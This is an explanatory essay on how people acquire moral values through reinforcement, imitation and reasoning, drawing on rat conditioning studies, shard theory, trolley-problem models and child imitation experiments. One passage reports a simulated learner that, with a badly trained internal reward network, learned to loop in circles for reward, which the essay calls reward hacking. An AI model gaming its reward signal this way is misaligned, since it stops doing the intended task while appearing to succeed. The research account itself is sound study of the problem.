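# How people acquire moral values: reinforcement, imitation, culture and moral reasoning

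## What does it mean to learn a moral value?

A moral value is something a person treats as good, bad, required or forbidden in itself, not only as a means to something else. A woman who values honesty, for example, tells a shopkeeper that he has given her too much change, without first working out what she stands to gain. She might have learned this value in several ways. Her parents may have praised her for owning up and punished her for lying. She may have copied a father who never lied, or grown up among people who valued straight answers. Or someone may have persuaded her by argument, perhaps by pointing out that she resented other people's lies and had no reason to think they minded hers any less.

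All four routes probably play some part in most people's lives, and someone who meets the honest adult cannot tell which mattered most. Learning from reward and punishment has the most exact theory, and its vocabulary appears in much of the argument about the other three.

### Four things that learning can change

"She learned to be honest" can mean several things. It may mean that she knows a norm, which is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. A person can know the norm against lying without following it, as a con man does. It may mean that she judges lying to be wrong, whether she or a stranger does it. It may mean only that she lies less than she did. Or it may mean that honesty has become an end for her, something she wants for its own sake.

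These changes can happen separately. A boy who stops lying because his mother always finds out may have changed only his behaviour. Many people judge lying to be wrong and lie anyway. Ayars (2016) pointed out in *Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?* that people also learn to find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. For example, someone who fell ill after eating oysters may avoid them for life but not object to other people eating them.

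Psychologists call it internalization when a person comes to follow a norm for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, treat it as a matter of degree. On their account, people who have internalized a norm value it as an end and feel guilt or shame when they break it, while people who follow it for rewards or reputation have not internalized it. Because nobody can observe internalization directly, they asked 535 participants about three signs of it: whether they were motivated to follow a norm for its own sake, how important they thought it was, and whether concern for their reputation would change what they did. By these measures, participants had generally internalized norms about harm the most and conventional norms the least.

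That finding is about what people believe motivates them, and they can be wrong. Deutchman and Yang note that people also internalize conventions such as saying "please" and "thank you", so following a norm for its own sake does not make the norm a moral one.

### Reward and prediction error

Reinforcement is learning in which rewards and punishments change how likely a behaviour or thought is to recur. A reward is any outcome or internal signal that strengthens the behaviour or thought that led to it. Food, praise and a feeling of pride can all be rewards.

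On the standard theory, how much a person learns from a reward depends on how far she expected it. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected is the prediction error. Praise that surprises a child teaches her a lot, and praise that she fully expected teaches her nothing new. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972, and Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people come to want what they want, uses it to describe how a neutral thing gains value:

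V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the value the learner currently attaches to something, and R(t) is the reward that comes with it on this occasion. The term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner adds to the value each time.

Suppose a parent praises a child every time she shares a toy. The praise is worth 1, sharing starts with a value of 0, and α is 0.3.

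| Occasion | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

After five rounds of praise, sharing has a value of about 0.83. Each round closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the first adds 0.30 and the fifth only about 0.07. (Rescorla and Wagner had in mind cues that come before a reward, such as a light before food. Applying their rule to an act like sharing is a simplification.)

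If the parent stops praising, R falls to 0, and by the same arithmetic the value drops from 0.83 to about 0.14 after five unpraised occasions. This seems to be a problem for explaining moral values by reinforcement, because adults go on sharing and telling the truth long after the praise stops. Experimenters do see such fading, which they call extinction. But Rigoli notes that in conditioning experiments an extinguished response often returns when the animal meets the cue somewhere else, which suggests that the cue had kept some of its value. He says it is an open question whether the same holds for things that animals or people have learned to want.

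A prediction error doesn't have to involve anyone else's approval. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 realistic dilemmas in sequence and showed them the outcome of each choice before the next. Every dilemma set a moral rule against a weighing of costs and benefits, as when someone must choose between telling a friend the truth about his cooking and telling a white lie. In the first experiment, cost–benefit choices always turned out well for one group, and the share of people making them rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. In the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and the share making cost–benefit choices fell from 55.7% to 44.3%.

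In the model Maier and colleagues propose, the reward is the person's own judgment of how right or wrong her decision was. When that judgment is better than she expected, she relies more on the way of deciding that led to it. But to judge her decision, she must already care about something, such as whether people get hurt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people learn how to act on what they already care about than that they learn to care about new things.

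### Stored value and foreseen value

The 0.83 in the example is a stored number. The child can act on it without remembering the praise or predicting what sharing will bring her today. Researchers call this kind of value model-free, because using it requires no model of which actions lead to which outcomes. A person works out model-based value at the moment of choice, by imagining where each action would lead and how good or bad that would be.

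To do this she needs beliefs about consequences and a reward function, which assigns a degree of desirability to each outcome she can foresee. Rigoli gives the example of someone in a kitchen for whom the fridge is worth 0 and the chocolate bar inside it is worth 10. The fridge is only a means to the chocolate, which is an end. Some things are both, such as running for a person who enjoys it and also does it for her health.

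In an example from Cushman (2013), a person might tell George the truth because lying is wrong, or because deceiving him would eventually harm him. Cushman links value attached to the act itself with model-free learning, and value attached to the outcome with model-based learning. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, drew the same parallel. A person who decides by the consequences can switch to lying as soon as she learns that the truth would hurt George more. The values stored by model-free learning are quick to use but slow to correct because, as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains, the learner has to update them bit by bit through new experience.

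There is some evidence that people attach value to acts in this direct way. Cushman describes a study in which participants performed pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at someone or smacking a toy baby on a tabletop. They knew that nobody would be hurt, yet their blood vessels narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion. The response was stronger than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements without the pretend harm. If the thought of an injury had caused it, watching should have had the same effect. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves.

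Something can have stored value without being an end, because a habit can also run without any thought of consequences, and a person may not care about her habits at all. If honesty is an end for her, she will take unfamiliar steps for the sake of it. She can do this only if the stored value becomes part of the reward function she uses when she plans.

### How a means becomes an end

In conditioned reinforcement, a neutral thing becomes rewarding after being repeatedly paired with a reward. In the standard experiment, researchers show rats a light and then give them food, many times. Later they introduce a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and the rats press it again and again.

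They may now want the light itself, or they may be pressing because food used to follow the light and they expect it to again. In the second case the light is still a means to food, but the pressing looks the same.

A devaluation test shows whether a rat wants a light for itself or only as a way to get food. The experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat and then checks whether it will still work for the light. If the rat wanted the light only for the food, it no longer has a reason to press the lever. Parkinson and colleagues ran this test in 2005. As Rigoli describes it, they first paired a visual cue with sugar water, then gave the rats the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Afterwards, the rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself. On his account, the pairing with food gave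 the cue a stored value, which then entered the reward function.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got the same result in a separate test. Their rats learned that a cue came before flavoured sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some of the rats injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, until these rats refused the pellets. The other rats got the same injections on days without pellets. The rats were then given a lever and a chain for the first time. One produced the cue and the other produced a control cue. The rats worked more for the cue that had come with food (p = 0.043), and devaluing the pellets made no detectable difference. An old habit of pressing cannot explain this result, because the response was new. The experiment used only eleven rats, though,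 so it could easily have missed a modest effect of devaluation.

In the same paper, Burke and colleagues trained another cue to call to mind one particular food but carry little of the general good feeling that comes with food. Rats worked for that cue too. So an animal may work for a cue because of what it has come to feel about the cue or because of the specific thing the cue predicts, and an experimenter cannot tell which without devaluation.

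Knowing that something leads to a reward is not enough to make it valuable. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) played rats one sound followed by another, and only later paired the second sound with food. The rats worked out the connection and went to the food port when they heard the first sound, but they would not press a lever to hear it. When the experimenters instead paired the second sound with food before playing the two sounds in sequence, the rats did press for the first sound. It seems to have gained value only through pairing with something already valuable. Reviewers of the paper questioned whether working for a cue is a good test of stored value, since foreseen value might produce the same behaviour.

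Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to pursue some things for their own sake, even though those things were only useful as means, because this saves effort. Nobody can think through every consequence of every move in chess, and a person who simply treats money as worth having doesn't have to calculate what each coin will eventually buy.

Honesty might develop in a similar way. A child tells the truth to win her parents' approval, and after years of associating the two, she wants to be honest whether or not they approve. The matching test would be whether she still tells the truth once their approval has stopped mattering to her. This is more demanding than testing whether she is honest when nobody is looking, since she may still care about approval and worry about being found out. Even if she passes, she might be honest for some other reward, such as her friends' respect, so a thorough tester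 would have to rule out those rewards too.

A light is also much simpler than honesty, which covers many acts that look nothing alike. Rigoli speculates that people learn such a value by inferring what the approved acts have in common. For example, someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents may infer that these all show respect for tradition, and then pursue that value in situations that are new to her. He stresses that nobody has tested this yet.

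Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper about AI systems that would learn what people value, went further and proposed that human values are concepts of this sort. On his account, people form these concepts from situations in which they received rewards, and then come to value them for their own sake. Shard theory, a later proposal from AI alignment research, is similar but more detailed. Rigoli thinks people acquire values not only through pairing with rewards but also through what he calls imitative incentive learning, in which a person adopts an end that she sees someone else pursue.

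On the reinforcement-only account, a person's own history of reward and punishment explains which values they hold. The three other routes to acquiring values are copying other people, absorbing the rules of a culture, and reasoning from what one already believes.

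## How much of morality can reward and punishment explain?

Adults keep promises when nobody will thank them for it, and they condemn murder although nobody ever punished them for committing one. These facts refute a crude reinforcement-only account, in which reward and punishment only make acts more or less frequent. In stronger versions, reward also strengthens thoughts, and a child eventually learns to reward herself.

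### From juice to friendship

Pope, Turner and colleagues set out the most ambitious version, shard theory, in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. They wanted to predict what artificial agents would come to value, so they looked to people as the only known generally intelligent agents that learn from reward.

The theory assumes that a newborn's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of a person's thinking, begins with more or less random connections, and that deeper regions contain simple innate reward circuits. These circuits can respond to sugar on the tongue but cannot recognise an honest answer. The child also learns a model of the world by constantly predicting what she will see and hear next.

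On this account, genes can do little more, because they have no access to the concepts a child will form. To instill a fear of death directly, for example, genes would have to build a circuit that detects thoughts about death. But each child forms the concept of death for herself, at a location in the brain that genes could not specify.

Suppose an infant gets some juice into her mouth. The sugar sets off a reward circuit, which strengthens whatever thoughts were active shortly before and makes them more likely to recur in similar situations. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) suggests that an innate circuit could do this by following a simple rule, which is to strengthen everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. This rule strengthens the thought that made her reach for the juice pouch, but also a kick of the leg that happened at the same time. Only reaching leads to juice again,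 so over many drinks it keeps gaining strength while kicking doesn't.

At first the result is little more than a reflex that makes her reach when she sees a pouch, but it grows with experience. If crying brings an adult with juice, she sees the juice and reaches for it, and the reward strengthens the crying too. Later she learns to go where the juice usually is. Pope and Turner call this kind of learned influence, which affects her choices only in certain situations, a shard.

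Shard theorists think friendship develops in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see her friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, she has a friendship shard. Because many different things regularly come before any given reward, shard theorists expect people to end up with many values.

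### How shards plan and bargain

The infant reaches for juice that she can see. A few years later she can picture the juice inside a closed fridge and plan how to get it. Imagining a plan that ends in juice activates her juice shard, which makes her more likely to adopt that plan. Pope and Turner call this the shard "bidding" for the plan. If her friendship shard is also active, it may bid for leaving the last pouch for a friend, and what she does depends on how strongly each shard influences her.

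The offers made by parts of her brain are a metaphor, but the idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions each control one behaviour, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and the region with the strongest signal gets control of the muscles.

Adults can also foresee how rewards would change them. The overview describes a woman who is offered a place at a top law school but worries that a career in big-firm law would bring out her selfish side. She turns the offer down, even though the salary would help her get other things she wants. In the theory's terms, the career would strengthen an egotistical shard by repeatedly rewarding it, and her other shards are still strong enough to outweigh it. Most people avoid heroin for a similar reason, even though they know how rewarding it would be.

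Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, but the person who has those thoughts need not be aiming at reward. If people simply wanted as much reward as possible, it would be hard to explain why they avoid heroin. A woman whose parents praised her for honesty can come to value honesty itself, and she may refuse a job in which lying pays, because she doesn't want to become a liar. The overview describes moral philosophy in a similar way, as a person's search for one policy that suits all her shards.

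This is much more plausible than the crude version, but it is an untested research programme. In the overview, the authors left the experiments for later and thought the attempt would probably fail. Replying to readers of the original post, they agreed that evolution gives children some nudges, for example towards friendship and away from disgusting things, but denied that genes specify values in detail, although political attitudes are partly heritable. Pope discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP (June 2023), where the host introduced it as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

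### How harmful acts come to feel bad

Psychologists have worked out the reinforcement account in more detail for one part of morality, the aversion to harming people. In the models that Cushman and Crockett published in 2013, harmful acts acquire a negative stored value.

Suppose a toddler hits her brother, he cries, and their father tells her off. Both the crying and the scolding are unpleasant for her, so hitting comes to feel bad too. The psychologist James Blair proposed that people naturally find others' distress unpleasant and that children learn to dislike the acts that cause it. As Cushman reports, Blair and his colleagues found that psychopaths react less to signs of distress and have trouble learning to avoid acts that turn out badly. One would expect both findings if people normally learn their aversion to violence in the way Blair suggests.

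Cushman's model uses a learning rule that goes further than Rescorla and Wagner's. The learner treats the value she has already stored for the next event as if it were itself a reward or punishment. In simplified form, if B follows A:

new V(A) = V(A) + α(R + V(B) − V(A))

Suppose her brother's crying is worth −1 to the toddler, hitting him starts at 0, and α is again 0.3. With no other reward or punishment, R is 0, and hitting has a value of −0.30 after the first fight. If the fights always start when she grabs his toy, then in the second fight grabbing gets a value of 0.3 × −0.30, or −0.09, even though nobody has punished her for it. A bad outcome can lower the value of acts that come several steps before it, and the child doesn't need to remember why those acts feel bad.

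There is good evidence that brains learn by something like this rule. When experimenters gave monkeys juice after a visual cue, dopamine neurons at first fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that the cue predicted juice, the same neurons fired at the cue instead. Researchers have found similar patterns in people who receive social rewards, including approval for giving to charity.

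Cushman applies the model to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people say it is acceptable to flip a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person, but few say it is acceptable to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Both actions kill one person and save five, so comparing outcomes would not separate them. But most people have seen pushing end badly many times, on playgrounds and in films, and flipping a switch has no such history. If this history explains the difference, then pushing a man with the hands should seem worse than pushing him with the buttocks, even with the same amount of contact and force, because people seldom do harm in the second way. Nobody had tested this prediction when Cushman made it.

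People also judge it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, even when they only have to flip a switch. For example, they think it worse to open a trapdoor that drops a man into the trolley's path than to divert the trolley towards a man on a side track. Cushman explains this by treating the choice of a goal as a mental act that can have a stored value. Anyone who opens the trapdoor has to adopt the goal of harming a person, which has usually led to tears and punishment, while diverting the trolley requires only the goal of diverting it.

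Crockett explains the same judgments differently. Her model combines stored value and foreseen value with a set of fixed reflexes, including a tendency to hold back when something bad is coming. All three contribute to an action's total, and the action with the highest total is the most likely choice. The reflexes also affect how people think through consequences. When people imagine the results of an act and come to something horrible, they tend to stop there, so later consequences count for less.

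Suppose that saving five lives is worth 5 and one death is worth −1, so that flipping the switch has a total value of 4 in both cases. Suppose also that people give only half weight to the death and to anything that depends on it. On the side track, only the death loses weight, and the total rises to 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue depends on the death and loses weight with it, so the total falls to 2. (The numbers are only an illustration, but the logic is Crockett's.)

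If Crockett is right, some of what looks like a learned moral value comes from an untaught reflex. Cushman likewise thinks that many aversions to acts do not come from reward and punishment. The aversion to incest between siblings, for example, seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism that responds to growing up in the same household. So neither of the two leading psychological models fully supports the claim that reinforcement alone explains morality.

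### Pretend murder

*Simulating Murder* (2012), by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, found that pretend harms made people's blood vessels narrow. Some of the 108 participants performed five fake attacks. They fired a fake gun, smacked a doll, hit an actor's false shin with a hammer, hit a rubber hand with a rock, and drew a rubber knife across the actor's throat. Others watched someone else do these things. The rest made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf.

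Before each action, participants spent a minute thinking about what was going to happen. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow, and compared it with each person's level at rest. These were the average changes:

| What participants did | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the pretend harm | +75 | +47 |
| Watched the pretend harm | +34 | +10 |
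| Made a harmless movement | +29 | −28 |

Before anyone had performed or watched an action, resistance had already risen by about 90 among those who were going to attack and by about 30 in each of the other groups. Despite this difference in bodily response, those who had watched reported afterwards that they felt about as bad as those who had attacked.

The connection with moral judgment is weaker. Performing the attacks did not detectably change how participants judged moral dilemmas afterwards. People whose blood vessels narrowed more were less willing to endorse harming one person to save several, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.32). The researchers also lost the physiological data of 33 participants, mostly through equipment failures and errors.

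*Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) argues that people condemn harm by others partly because they would find it aversive to do the same thing themselves. Cushman describes related studies in which participants rated how upset they would be by, for example, stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break his leg. Those who disliked the idea of the harmless stabbing were more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. Their dislike of seeing injuries predicted this condemnation weakly or not at all.

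This is evidence that people find certain acts aversive apart from the results, but it doesn't show that they learned the aversion through reward and punishment. The participants in the pretend-harm study were mostly Harvard undergraduates, who presumably hadn't learned it from the consequences of shooting someone. Cushman replies that people can also acquire stored value by watching others or by being told what happens. In experiments with electric shocks, people who had only seen someone else receive a shock after a certain cue began to sweat when they saw the cue themselves.

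That answer is reasonable, but it stretches the reinforcement-only account, because a film about gun violence is only loosely part of a person's own history of reward and punishment. There is also very little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments, other things being equal, which is the account's most direct prediction.

### When the caregiver leaves

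The standard learning rule implies that if parents stop praising a child for sharing, sharing will soon lose most of its value for her. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) proposed that children avoid this by learning to predict their parents' rewards and using the prediction as a reward when the parents are away. They built an artificial learner to test whether this would work.

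The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a few blocks in the way. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and nothing else in the grid is rewarding. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square, because moving still carries a penalty and no longer brings any reward.

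Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner an extra network, which they trained on the caregiver's past rewards until it could predict how much she would reward any given action. This learner's total reward was:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the environment, here the penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the predicted caregiver's reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 once she has gone, so the predicted reward then replaces hers. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

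The learner could also keep learning without the caregiver. In a further test, the caregiver trained it on grids with a single block and then left. The learner practised for another 6,000 rounds on grids with five blocks, guided only by its internal reward. It ended up doing better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05), and not detectably worse than a learner that still received the caregiver's real rewards (p = 0.32). With only ten runs of each, though, the test could have missed a modest shortfall.

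Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think this works because it is easier to recognise success than to achieve it. The extra network only has to evaluate the current action, while the learner has to find a series of actions that leads to the goal. Similarly, a child may recognise a fair division of a cake long before she can get her brothers to agree to one.

The learner could even internalize helping. In one version of the task, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached the green square, which could only happen if the learner first moved a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, the learner kept clearing the path for the other player, in grids it had not seen before.

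The extra network failed when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on only a twelfth of the usual data. Once the caregiver had gone, the learner reached the green square less often, even though its internal reward rose. It had learned to go round in loops because the badly trained network rewarded looping. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Similarly, a child who has learned only that apologies please her parents might apologise constantly without putting anything right.

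A subtler problem arises when the caregiver rewards a means to the goal. A real parent would probably praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, before the other player arrived. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. It cannot tell whether the caregiver approves of something for its own sake or for what it leads to.

The simulation shows that an internal reward could sustain a value after the caregiver has gone, but not that children have such a reward. The value persists partly because of the simulation's design. The extra network learns only from the caregiver's rewards, so it stops learning when she leaves, and the lack of further rewards doesn't lower its predictions. A real child might notice that nobody praises sharing any more and come to expect less praise. Or she might maintain the value by imagining her parents'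 approval, if she finds that rewarding.

### Respect for tradition

A value such as respect for tradition is harder to recognise than a green square because it is not tied to any one act. Rigoli suggests that people infer such a value from what the approved acts have in common, but he admits that this is speculative.

Cushman replies to this sort of difficulty that reward can strengthen mental acts, however abstract their content. A poker player keeps the rule "suppress emotions" in mind at the table and drops it after the game. If remembering the rule has brought rewards there before, he becomes more likely to remember it there again. Similarly, a girl whose grandparents are pleased whenever she asks what the family has always done may learn to ask herself that question more often. Shard theorists can say much the same, since they think reward strengthens whatever thoughts were active at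 the time, including abstract ones.

This explains how an abstract idea could gain value once the girl has it, but not why she arrives at that idea rather than another. The acts that show respect for tradition also please her grandmother and keep her out of trouble. The rewards are consistent with all three descriptions, so she needs some other way to choose between them. The learner with the boulder faced a simple form of this problem and could not have solved it from rewards alone.

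Her parents could also tell her the rule. Cushman concedes that explicit rules are awkward for his model, because people apply a rule such as "don't eat pork" by deliberate thought, even though it concerns an act rather than an outcome. He suggests that people turn such rules into something like habits, or find it rewarding to apply them. Either might explain why people keep following a rule, but the girl would still have learned its content from her parents' words.

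### Changing one's mind in an evening

A man who has eaten pork all his life might hear from a friend one evening how farmers raise pigs and never eat pork again. Stored values are supposed to change gradually through experience, but he has had no new experience of pork.

In Crockett's model, people can train their stored values by imagining what an act would lead to, much as they would by living through it. If imagined outcomes count as much as real ones, imagining an outcome vividly five times at a learning rate of 0.3 would close 83% of the gap between the old value and the new one. Imagined outcomes may well count for less. Cushman notes that the brain's prediction-error signals seem weaker when people watch someone else receive a reward than when they receive it themselves.

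A shard theorist might answer that the conversation changed the man's model of the world but not his values. He already cared about animals, and now he knows that this concern applies to what he eats.

Both answers work only if he already cared about something relevant. If he had not cared about the suffering of pigs, he would have learned nothing from imagining it. So reinforcement may explain why he already minded suffering, but he gave up pork because of what his friend told him. This is a sensible way to combine the two explanations, though it gives reasoning a larger role than the reinforcement-only account seems to allow.

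The overview acknowledges a related gap in shard theory. As people get older, they become better at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. Innate reward circuits can't process the reasons something was a mistake, so the theory has no good explanation of how this hindsight changes what people value. The overview tentatively suggests that people learn to control which thoughts they dwell on, and so strengthen or weaken their own shards.

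### Values that keep costing

Suppose a nurse reports her hospital for falsifying records. She loses her job and most of her friends, but ten years later she says she would do it again. If reward and punishment fully explained moral values, these losses should have weakened the value that led her to speak up.

Cushman can explain why she didn't weigh the costs beforehand. Many people treat certain acts, such as buying and selling organs, as forbidden whatever the benefits. A value stored with the act itself would produce this indifference to outcomes. But stored values are also supposed to change with experience, and her experience was terrible.

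According to shard theory, she might have foreseen that keeping quiet would gradually turn her into someone who keeps quiet, and acted to prevent it. That helps explain her decision, but her loyalty to it ten years later needs further explanation. The obvious candidate is an internal reward of the kind that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated. Perhaps she feels proud when she thinks of what she did, or would feel unbearably guilty if she had stayed silent, and this outweighs everything she lost. Their learner also kept going to the green square after the caregiver had gone, despite a penalty for each step. However, it gave up very little to do so. A reward of 0.4 offsets the penalty for only eight steps forward, and the researchers did not test what happens when acting on a value requires a much larger sacrifice.

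This answer fits either outcome too easily, because a defender can always say that a person who keeps a value that demands sacrifice must be getting enough internal reward from it, and that a person who gives it up was not. The reinforcement framework is flexible enough to hold many different explanations. Morris and Cushman (2018) used this flexibility in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* to bring a variety of existing theories about why people follow norms into a single scheme. But fitting the nurse into the scheme afterwards does not show that reward and punishment explain her values. Someone who claims that they do would have to measure her internal reward independently, or predict from her upbringing that she would hold out when her colleagues did not.

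## Can people come to value something by copying others?

Suppose the nurse's father once gave up a good job rather than sign a false report. Nobody rewarded or punished his daughter for what he did, but she might still have learned honesty from him.

Children often copy adults without adopting their values. A girl who sees her father hand back extra change in a shop might copy only the action, and push coins across the counter whenever she plays shop. She might copy his choice because she assumes he knows something she doesn't, such as that shopkeepers count the till and get angry if money is missing. Or she might adopt his goal and want to be honest herself. She has acquired a moral value only in the third case, but she may hand back extra change in any of the three.

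To tell these cases apart, we have to see what she does when the situation changes. If she copied only the act of returning money, that won't help her decide what to say about a vase she has broken. If she copied his choice because he seemed to know better, she may keep the money once she learns that this shopkeeper never counts the till. If she has come to value honesty for its own sake, she has a reason to admit she broke the vase and to return the money even to this shopkeeper.

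### Hitting a doll

In 1961 the psychologists Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross had nursery-school children watch an adult attack a large inflatable doll called Bobo. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult. Rigoli reports that when the children later had a chance to play with the doll without the adult there, they were more likely to attack it than children who had not watched an adult. Many also repeated the adult's particular blows and phrases. This is hard to explain if people learn only from the consequences of their own behaviour, because nobody had rewarded these children for hitting the doll.

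In 1965 Bandura published a second version, in which children watched a film of an adult attacking the doll. In one ending someone rewarded the adult, in another someone punished him, and in a third nothing happened. Children who had seen the punishment imitated the adult less. Bandura then offered all the children treats for showing him what the adult had done, and most of the difference disappeared, so the children who had held back had learned the attacks about as well as the others.

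This led psychologists to distinguish learning from performance. A child can learn how to do something by watching and not do it until she has a reason to. So a child who doesn't copy a bad example may still have learned from it. Copying also doesn't show that she has acquired a value. The treats changed the children's behavior within minutes, but they are unlikely to have changed the children's values that quickly.

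Vicarious reinforcement is learning from the rewards and punishments that other people receive. Rigoli argues that it usually teaches people ways to achieve goals they already have. A child who sees someone punished for hitting a doll learns that hitting it leads to punishment, which she already wanted to avoid.

The 1961 experiment is more puzzling, because the adult got nothing for attacking the doll. Rigoli suggests that the children may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage it, and adopted that goal themselves. A simpler explanation is that a doll that bounces back is fun to hit, and the adult had shown the children how to play with it and that grown-ups allowed it. If they had wanted to damage the doll, they should have been just as happy to puncture it with a pin.

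### Copying useless actions

Children also copy actions that achieve nothing. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, then used it to get the reward through an opening lower down. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children tended to copy the whole routine. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip that step, but the children still copied it.

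Copying unnecessary actions is called over-imitation, and it is hard to stop. In 2007 Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil praised children for spotting unnecessary actions and later told them not to copy any, but the children still did. Lyons and his colleagues concluded that when children see an adult do something to an object on purpose, they automatically assume that the action is needed to make the object work.

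If this is right, a child who pokes the stick into the top of the box wants only the reward inside and is mistaken about how to get it. Other psychologists think that children imitate to bond with the person they are copying or to show that they belong to the group. In that case, the useless step is a means to something else the child already wants. She might also think that the step is part of the proper way to open the box, which would make it a norm for her. We can't tell which of these explanations is true from over-imitation alone.

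Children can also copy an aim without copying the movements. Williamson, Jaswal and Meltzoff describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do various things with toys. When the toddlers had their turn, they did what he had been trying to do instead of repeating his mistakes. So children under two can work out what someone is trying to do, which they would need to do to adopt that person's aim. But these toddlers may not have adopted the adult's aim, because they may simply have enjoyed getting the toys to work.

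### Adopting another person's end

In Rigoli's imitative incentive learning, a person can come to value a new goal just by seeing someone else pursue it. The goal does not have to be paired with a reward, as it does in conditioned reinforcement.

Rigoli proposes this process because he thinks the usual explanations of unrewarded imitation don't cover every case. Some imitation is automatic, as when people unconsciously match each other's expressions, and some is social, as when a boy takes up a friend's game to be with the friend. But neither explanation easily fits a child who is alone and finds her own way to achieve what she saw someone else trying to achieve.

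There is little direct evidence that people come to value something by copying others. Rigoli discusses a 2004 experiment by Aarts and colleagues in which people who read about someone trying to make money pursued money more themselves, but only if they were already interested in it. The story seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had.

He also discusses experiments, by Garvert and colleagues among others, in which people made choices on behalf of someone else. In one, participants chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, first for themselves and then for another person. After each choice for the other person, they learned which option that person preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's. They may have adopted that person's attitude to waiting. But the feedback also told them whether they had chosen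 correctly, which may have rewarded or punished their own way of choosing.

Rigoli thinks the best evidence comes from *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation* (Greer and Singer-Dudek, 2008), a study of six children aged 3 to 5. At first the children would work for a favourite food but not for small plastic discs (or, for one child, pieces of string), and getting these for correct answers did not help them learn anything new.

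Each child then did a task next to another child. A partition hid the other child's work, but the participant could see that child getting discs. The participant never got any, however well she did. This continued until she repeatedly asked for discs or tried to take them from the other child. When the experimenters repeated the original tests, all six children worked for discs and learned new things when discs were the reward.

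### Why did the children want the discs?

According to Rigoli, the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs, and so came to want them too. He rules out conditioned reinforcement partly because, as he describes the experiment, the children did nothing but watch. But Greer and Singer-Dudek report that the children worked throughout and got nothing for it. So they may have wanted the discs because they kept being left out.

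Later experiments tested this. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, experimenters put strings or toothpicks in a cup in front of an empty chair and refused to let a preschooler have them. This alone did not make the three children in the experiment want them. When the experimenters did the same with another child present, all three would afterwards work for the strings and toothpicks. Being refused something in front of another child might therefore be enough to make a child value it.

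Who the other person is also matters. Singer-Dudek, Chang and Longano had each of three preschoolers do the same task as an adult, and repeatedly gave the adult an object that they refused the child. The children came to value the object only after another child took the adult's place.

This is a problem for the simplest version of imitative incentive learning, because an adult can pursue an end as visibly as a child can. Perhaps children assume that what adults collect isn't relevant to them, or mind being left out only when the other person is their equal. The order of the conditions may also have made a difference. In both experiments, the condition that failed came first, so the participants had already been refused over many sessions by the time another child appeared. With three children in each experiment, it's hard to tell how much the order mattered.

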